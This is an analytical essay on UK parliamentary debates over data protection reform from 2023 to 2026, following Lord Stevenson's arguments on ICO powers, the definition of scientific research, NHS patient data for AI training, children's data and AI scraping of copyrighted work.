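In his Second Reading speech of 19 November 2024, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024), Stevenson compared the ICO with two other regulators. The Online Safety Act had given Ofcom power over technology companies and the effects of their algorithms, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act had given the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) what he called "new and innovative powers" over commercial interests. He said Labour's bill had missed the chance to strengthen the ICO as a "third leg" able to regulate the use of data in an "AI-dominated world".

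He wanted all three because a company that trains an AI system on personal data may raise a safety problem for Ofcom and a competition problem for the CMA, but neither regulator's main job is to ask whether the company should have used the data at all. Stevenson also wanted a "top-to-toe" revision of the GDPR to cover how organisations capture, store and share data. He did not list the powers the ICO lacked.

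His criticism was a little harsh, because the bill did add some powers. Like its predecessor, it let the ICO require people to attend interviews during an investigation and raised the maximum fines for unlawful electronic marketing. These were general powers, though, and gave the ICO no new role in checking AI systems before their release. The enforcement figures are a harder problem for his argument, because if the ICO seldom used the powers it had, giving it more might have changed little without more money and a greater willingness to act.

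All of this concerns what the regulator could do to companies. Stevenson did not discuss its independence from ministers in that speech, although he ended this part of the speech with a call to "empower the regulators, and in turn empower Parliament". His 2018 warning about delegated powers is more relevant, but it was not about the regulator. He may well have shared Young's concern, and a stronger regulator controlled by a minister would have done little for his purpose, but the argument for a third leg doesn't depend on that concern.

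Knight had said much the same about the 2023–24 bill. According to Connected by Data's summary of the December 2023 debate, he thought ministers had missed the opportunity to strengthen the ICO to regulate the use of data in AI, and that the bill provided no new oversight of the most advanced technologies. Stevenson added the comparison with Ofcom and the CMA, and was criticising his own party's government, which by then had had an opportunity to fix the problem Knight described.

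### The Commission Labour created

The 2025 Act kept the board, the main objective and the duties to consider innovation and competition. It added a duty to consider that children may be less aware of the risks of data use, but this duty too applies only where the regulator thinks it relevant. Lord Russell of Liverpool, a crossbencher, called that wording "vague and weaselly" during the bill's committee stage.

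Labour dropped the statement of strategic priorities and ministers' power to recommend changes to codes, but kept the panels and impact assessments. It also left the existing rules on high-risk data use in place, as Edwards had asked. In the ICO's *Information Commissioner's updated response to the Data (Use and Access) (DUA) Bill*, he welcomed Labour's bill as a "positive package of reform". He had welcomed the Conservative bill in almost the same words, so his support is a poor guide to how much the ministerial powers mattered.

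Ministers still choose the non-executive members. In March 2026 Clement-Jones said that the Act had "traded independence for bureaucratic convenience". Lord Leong replied for the government that spreading power across a board, rather than leaving it with one person, would make the regulator more independent (Parallel Parliament, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations*, 2026).

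Events soon gave Leong's argument some support. *UK's top data and AI regulator quits in a historic first* (Stan, 2026) reported that Edwards resigned that June after admitting to "inappropriate" humour. The government named seven non-executive board members on 15 July and began looking for a chair. None has a background in data protection law, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *IC Board members named as part of broader data policy planning*, so the board will rely heavily on its staff for that expertise.

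The Commission began work with an interim chief executive, Paul Arnold, and no permanent chair. *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), a notice from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, stated that the regulator's role and powers had not changed. It quoted Peacock, by then a minister, who had argued for an independent regulator while in opposition.

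Complaints about weak enforcement have continued. Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO* counts one case of "regulatory action" in 2024 out of 25,582 complaints, and more than 70 organisations and experts have demanded an inquiry. On 26 November 2026 the government launched a narrower inquiry, led by the barrister Karon Monaghan KC. According to DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026), the inquiry will examine the Commission's culture and governance, how it handles staff concerns and its relationship with DCMS, the department that now oversees it. Monaghan is due to report in the first quarter of 2027.

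## Research, reuse of personal data and the training of AI

The bill would have put a broad definition of scientific research, which included commercial work, into data protection law. Because the law restricts research less than most other uses of personal data, critics feared that AI companies would pass off product development as research. Attempts to narrow the definition failed in March 2024. Stevenson took up the issue that November, when Labour's replacement bill included nearly identical clauses, and he was most worried about NHS patient records. The Lords later limited the definition to research in the public interest, but the Commons removed the limit.

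### What the clauses would have changed

The UK GDPR already let researchers reuse data that an organisation had gathered for another purpose, and sometimes let them override a person's objection. But its articles did not define scientific research. The closest it came to a definition was Recital 159, one of the introductory passages that help courts interpret the regulation but are not binding.

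Clause 2 would have given the recital's approach legal force. It would have covered "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", commercial or not, whoever paid for it. A public health study would have counted as scientific research only if it was in the public interest. Three other clauses would have affected how researchers could get and reuse data.

- Clause 3 dealt with consent, which normally has to be for a specific purpose. People could have consented to a whole area of research if the researcher could not yet say exactly what the data was for. The request had to meet recognised ethical standards and, where possible, let people agree to only part of the research. Camrose gave the example of a cancer study that later narrows to one type of cancer.
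- Clause 6 loosened purpose limitation. It treated research as compatible with the original purpose if the researcher followed certain safeguards. It did the same for a list of public-interest purposes, such as protecting vulnerable people, and ministers could have changed the list by regulations.
- Clause 11 loosened the duty to tell people about a new use of data they had supplied themselves. Researchers would not have had to do so if it was impossible or took disproportionate effort.

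Camrose maintained that the government was changing the legal status of the research definitions but not their scope, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 3 Grand Committee debates in the Lords on 20th Mar 2024* (2024).

### A company with patient records

Suppose NHS hospitals send a company chest scans and patient records so that it can help doctors read the scans. The company now wants to use the data to train a diagnostic model that it will sell, and its contracts with the hospitals allow this.

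Data protection law would still cover the records if the patients' names were removed. Camrose confirmed that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the identifying details, is still personal data. Lord Davies of Brixton, a Labour backbencher, said that anyone who knew Tony Blair's date of birth and the dates of his two minor heart operations could find Blair's record in a medical dataset, even with the name removed. He wanted the law to keep medical data in secure research environments, where researchers send in their programs and take away only the results.

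Training the model would probably have counted as scientific research, and the plan to sell it would not have mattered. If the work was also a public health study, it would have had to be in the public interest. But Camrose said that the bill did not define public interest and that the organisation using the data would itself assess whether its study met that requirement.

Purpose limitation would then have been a fairly low barrier. The company would have needed fresh consent in most cases if the hospitals had relied on consent, but hospitals usually rely on their public duties instead. The company would still have needed a lawful ground for the new use and, because health data is special category data, an extra condition would also have applied. The usual condition for research, in the 2018 Act, requires the research to be in the public interest.

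The company would have had to anonymise the records unless that made the research impossible, and to use no more data than it needed. It might not have had to tell the patients. Under existing law, organisations that got data from someone else did not have to tell people if doing so would take disproportionate effort, so clause 11 would have made more difference to the hospitals than to the company.

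The strictest conditions come from the rules on confidential NHS data, which Lord Leong described in December 2024 during a debate on the successor bill (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024)). To use data that identifies patients, researchers need either the patient's consent or approval from the Health Research Authority, which takes advice from an independent group of experts. An ethics committee must also approve the project. Leong said that the bill would not change these rules.

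A company that collects heart rates through its own fitness app would probably not need those NHS approvals. The wide definition of research therefore mattered more for this kind of commercial data than for the hospital scans, though much of the debate was about patient records.

### Public interest, dissent and children

Clement-Jones opened the debate on these clauses on 20 March 2024 with Amendment 6, which would have required all research under clause 2 to be in the public interest. He feared that Meta would use people's data for its own purposes "under the guise of research". Jones, for Labour, asked why ministers had singled out public health when researchers could also use data on education or social housing. She said that people would not normally describe a private company's development of new products as scientific research.

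Camrose replied that research was already seen as generally being in the public interest, and that making researchers assess each project would create uncertainty and discourage them. The first argument weakened the second, because if nearly all research would pass the test, researchers had little to fear from it. He was more convincing about the paperwork, which a small university team would find harder to handle than Meta would. He also said the condition for public health was an extra safeguard for sensitive work.

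Clement-Jones also asked whether Recital 159 contained the word "commercial". Camrose did not know at first, but later said the word was not there and that the ICO's guidance already accepted commercial research. The recital does mention privately funded research, so the bill was less of a departure than Clement-Jones suggested.

Stevenson's Amendment 7 would have added to clause 3 a condition that people had been given a chance to object and had not done so. Camrose said this would undermine broad consent. The amendment would have added little, because clause 3 applied only to people who had agreed to take part. Amendments 132 and 133 mattered more because they dealt with objections to research that did not rely on consent. Camrose said that removing the existing exceptions to the right to object could stop long-term studies and compromise life-saving research.

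Kidron's Amendment 8 would have excluded children from broad consent. UK Parliament lists Jones, Clement-Jones and Harding as its other supporters. Camrose objected that it could prevent children and their parents from joining research into childhood diseases. This was a good objection to a complete exclusion, but it did not answer Kidron's complaint that academics had to meet much higher ethical standards than companies. Her Amendment 145 addressed that complaint by proposing a code of practice on children's data for all researchers. Harding supported the code because she thought all the meaningful AI research was happening in the private sector. Camrose would not add it without more consultation, but he agreed to look at what a consultation would involve with Kidron.

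Labour's own main proposal, Amendment 22, would have removed ministers' power to change the list of purposes in clause 6. Camrose said ministers needed the power to keep the list up to date. Harding called the power "extremely dangerous" because big technology companies would lobby future ministers to use it.

Clement-Jones withdrew Amendment 6, nobody moved 7 or 8, and clauses 2 and 3 went through unchanged.

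### Stevenson on the successor bill

Stevenson discussed the same provisions, by then clauses 67 and 68 of Labour's bill, in his Second Reading speech of 19 November 2024. He traced the definition of research to Recital 159, which he said was drafted in "extraordinarily broad terms". The recital covers technological development and demonstration as well as fundamental and applied research.

Lord Stevenson found it "rather curious" that the bill did not use the definitions of research that British law already had for funding the research councils and giving companies tax relief. The tax definition would have distinguished research from other work more clearly, since it requires an attempt to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty. A routine update to an app would not qualify. But the tax relief exists to reward commercial research, so a company training a new AI model could often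 still have met the definition.

Stevenson thought that the new "reasonableness" test might make things clearer for researchers. The crossbencher Viscount Colville of Culross later argued that it lowered the threshold, because an ordinary person rather than an expert in the field would decide what was reasonably scientific.

Officials had told Stevenson that the clauses only fine-tuned the law, and the government maintained that they created no new permissions to use or reuse data. But Kidron said in December 2024 that she had read briefings from 14 law firms and that all of them described the change as a loosening, expansion or broadening, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Grand Committee debates in the Lords on 10th Dec 2024* (2024). The briefings are good evidence of what companies would hear from their lawyers, though they do not prove that the officials were wrong about the law.

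In the same speech Stevenson said that "we also retain the requirement that research must be in the public interest". This was wrong about clause 67, which imposed that requirement only on public health studies, so Colville and others spent the next six months trying to extend it. Stevenson was closer to the truth about patient records, which concerned him most, because the 2018 Act had a separate condition for health data. But a company that reused shopping records or social media posts would not have had to meet either requirement.

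He mainly asked whether the new wording would change how the NHS could use and share patients' records. He feared that the wording "inadvertently waters down consent protections" and removes the safeguards of purpose limitation. He was more concerned because Wes Streeting, the Health Secretary, was then planning electronic "patient passports" and wanted to work with private companies to develop treatments from NHS data.

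Jones answered that the provisions did not change the legal obligations governing decisions to share data. In December Stevenson quoted this to her as an assurance about research, but she had been talking about other clauses, which set information standards for suppliers of health IT. She also said that the NHS did not provide data for "purely commercial purposes" such as insurance or marketing. This did not rule out providing data to a company that wanted to develop a treatment and profit from it.

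### His amendments on consent

Stevenson tabled his own amendments for Grand Committee on 10 December 2024, after a briefing from the campaign group Foxglove Legal and others. Amendment 70 would have stopped researchers from relying on broad consent, either as their lawful ground or to use special category data. Amendment 71 focused on NHS data, and Amendment 72 would have created a procedure to certify that research was in the public interest. Amendments 79 and 81 dealt with consent in the new rules on reuse, and Amendment 131 would have made consent one of the safeguards for research.

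He argued that clause 68 allowed "imputed" consent, which counted as meeting the strict legal standard even when it did not. This was somewhat overstated, because the patient would still have had to agree to something, though she would have lost the right to know exactly what. Leong replied that the clause reproduced the existing recital, that people could withdraw, and that researchers could not use broad consent if they already knew their specific purpose. The company with the chest scans knew what it wanted to build, so it could not have used broad consent.

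Stevenson used Amendment 79 to ask which kind of consent the rules on reuse referred to. Leong assured him that it was consent as defined in Article 4(11) of the UK GDPR. This did not resolve Stevenson's complaint that clause 68 changed the effect of that definition.

Amendment 131 would have changed much more than Amendment 70. Leong pointed out that the Health Research Authority advises researchers not to rely on consent under the UK GDPR, because patients may not feel free to refuse. Requiring consent in every case could have ruled out studies of old records whose subjects nobody could trace.

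Stevenson's argument about trust was stronger than his legal one. More than 3.3 million people had opted out of sharing their NHS data, which made the remaining data less useful. He said there must not be "even a whiff of watering down legal protections". He also asked who would decide whether health research was in the public interest, and whether a "rogue operator" would be trusted to judge its own work. Leong said assessing every project could delay important research. Stevenson accepted his offer of a technical briefing and withdrew Amendment 70.

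By January he had turned to the value of the data. He signed Kidron's Amendment 58, under which the government would have treated valuable public datasets as national assets, licensed access to them and reported on the returns. Stevenson, speaking as an accountant, said he had never seen a company put a value on data in its accounts. The amendment responded to a fear he had raised in December, that a company would offer the NHS a tempting sum for patient data worth far more. A higher price alone would not have given patients any more say, but the amendment also had provisions on consent.

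### Notice and children's data

Clause 77 of Labour's bill also carried over the exemption from telling people about the reuse of their data. Colville wanted to stop AI developers from arguing that they had scraped data on too many people to notify them all. Camrose, by then in opposition, tabled amendments with a similar aim, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Third Marshalled List of Amendments*.

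Stevenson signed a different set of amendments, led by Harding, which would have widened the exemption for marketing companies that use the open electoral register, the version anyone can buy. At Report stage on 21 January 2025 he said that making these companies notify everyone on the register was an "obvious injustice" at a time when Britain needed growth. He was willing to accept looser rules for some commercial uses, and his objections to the research clauses were narrower than his language about weakened protections might suggest.

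He was firmer about children's data. On the same day, Kidron proposed Amendment 20, which would have excluded it from the looser rules on reuse. Stevenson urged the minister, Lord Vallance, to let peers return to the issue at Third Reading, the bill's last stage in the Lords. He kept pressing until Vallance agreed in the form the House's rules required. Kidron then withdrew her amendment and thanked Stevenson for supporting it from the government benches.

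As a result, the government agreed at Third Reading to stronger wording on "children's higher protection matters", which online services must consider when they design how they use children's data. Stevenson's knowledge of procedure helped to secure this duty, although it concerned design and did not exclude children from the reuse rules.

### The vote on public interest

Colville had first tried to narrow the definition in December 2024. His amendments would have required researchers to use the data "solely" for research, in the public interest and under the supervision of an ethics committee. He cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as clearly scientific AI work, and Meta's use of Instagram posts to train its Llama models as an example of the threat. Stevenson spoke briefly in support, saying it would be "a grievous situation" if the government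 had opened a loophole in the protection of personal data.

At report stage, Colville retabled only the public-interest test, as Amendment 14. Camrose, who as a minister had rejected Clement-Jones's version ten months earlier, signed it. Labour had gone from supporting the test to opposing it. In the debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), Kidron said she had asked three times whether testing ways to keep children online could count as scientific research. Jones had written back that the ICO could decide case by case.

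Vallance argued that the test would be a heavy burden on researchers, and pointed to the Frascati principles, an international standard for identifying research. Colville replied that ICO guidance already interpreted public interest generously. The guidance included advancing academic knowledge and providing more efficient products to the public. This made the test easier for researchers to meet but also a weaker barrier to AI companies, many of which could say that their products were more efficient. The amendment would have helped most against projects that benefited only the company.

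The Lords voted for the amendment, but the Commons removed it. When the bill returned to the Lords in May 2025, the government said it would not widen what counts as scientific research, according to Westminster Brief, which reproduces the debate. This did little to reassure Kidron, because ministers had been unable to say whether her example already counted as scientific research.

Lord Winston, a Labour peer and scientist, called Colville's original amendment "really inappropriate", but he also thought the bill's definitions were flawed, because finding new applications for existing knowledge is the work of technologists, not scientists (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025)). Privacy Laws & Business' *Lords amend DUAB to require transparency in relation to AI models* reports that peers then tried a compromise that referred to legal and professional standards.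 The compromise did not become law either. The 2025 Act has the broad definition and applies a public-interest test only to public health studies.

### Scraping and copyright

Stevenson also complained that developers were copying books, journalism and other creative work from the internet to train AI without paying for it. He raised this only on the successor bill, and it is chiefly a copyright issue. Data protection law does not apply to a novel that contains no personal data.

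In November 2024 he asked why the government was not doing more to stop what seemed to be "theft of intellectual property on a mass scale". Jones said that scraping personal data had to comply with data protection law. Stevenson interrupted to ask about the creative work itself, and whether its owners would have to go to court. She said the government was working on an approach and would announce details in due course.

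The consultation that followed favoured a copyright exception that would let developers train on published work unless the owner had reserved the rights. Stevenson called this "a very substantial mistake" in a speech on 28 January 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Stevenson of Balmacara debates* (2025). He signed Kidron's copyright amendments although his own party's government opposed them. He said creators needed to know what developers had taken, to choose whether to allow it and to receive fair payment.

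Peers kept pressing the point, and on 12 May they voted by 272 to 125 to make AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they had used, according to The DPO Centre's *House of Lords push back on DUA Bill amendments* (2025). The government did not accept a disclosure duty, and the 2025 Act instead required ministers to publish, within nine months, a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of the economic effects of their options. The Act did not change copyright law, so owners who object to scraping were left with suing, the remedy Stevenson had asked Jones about.
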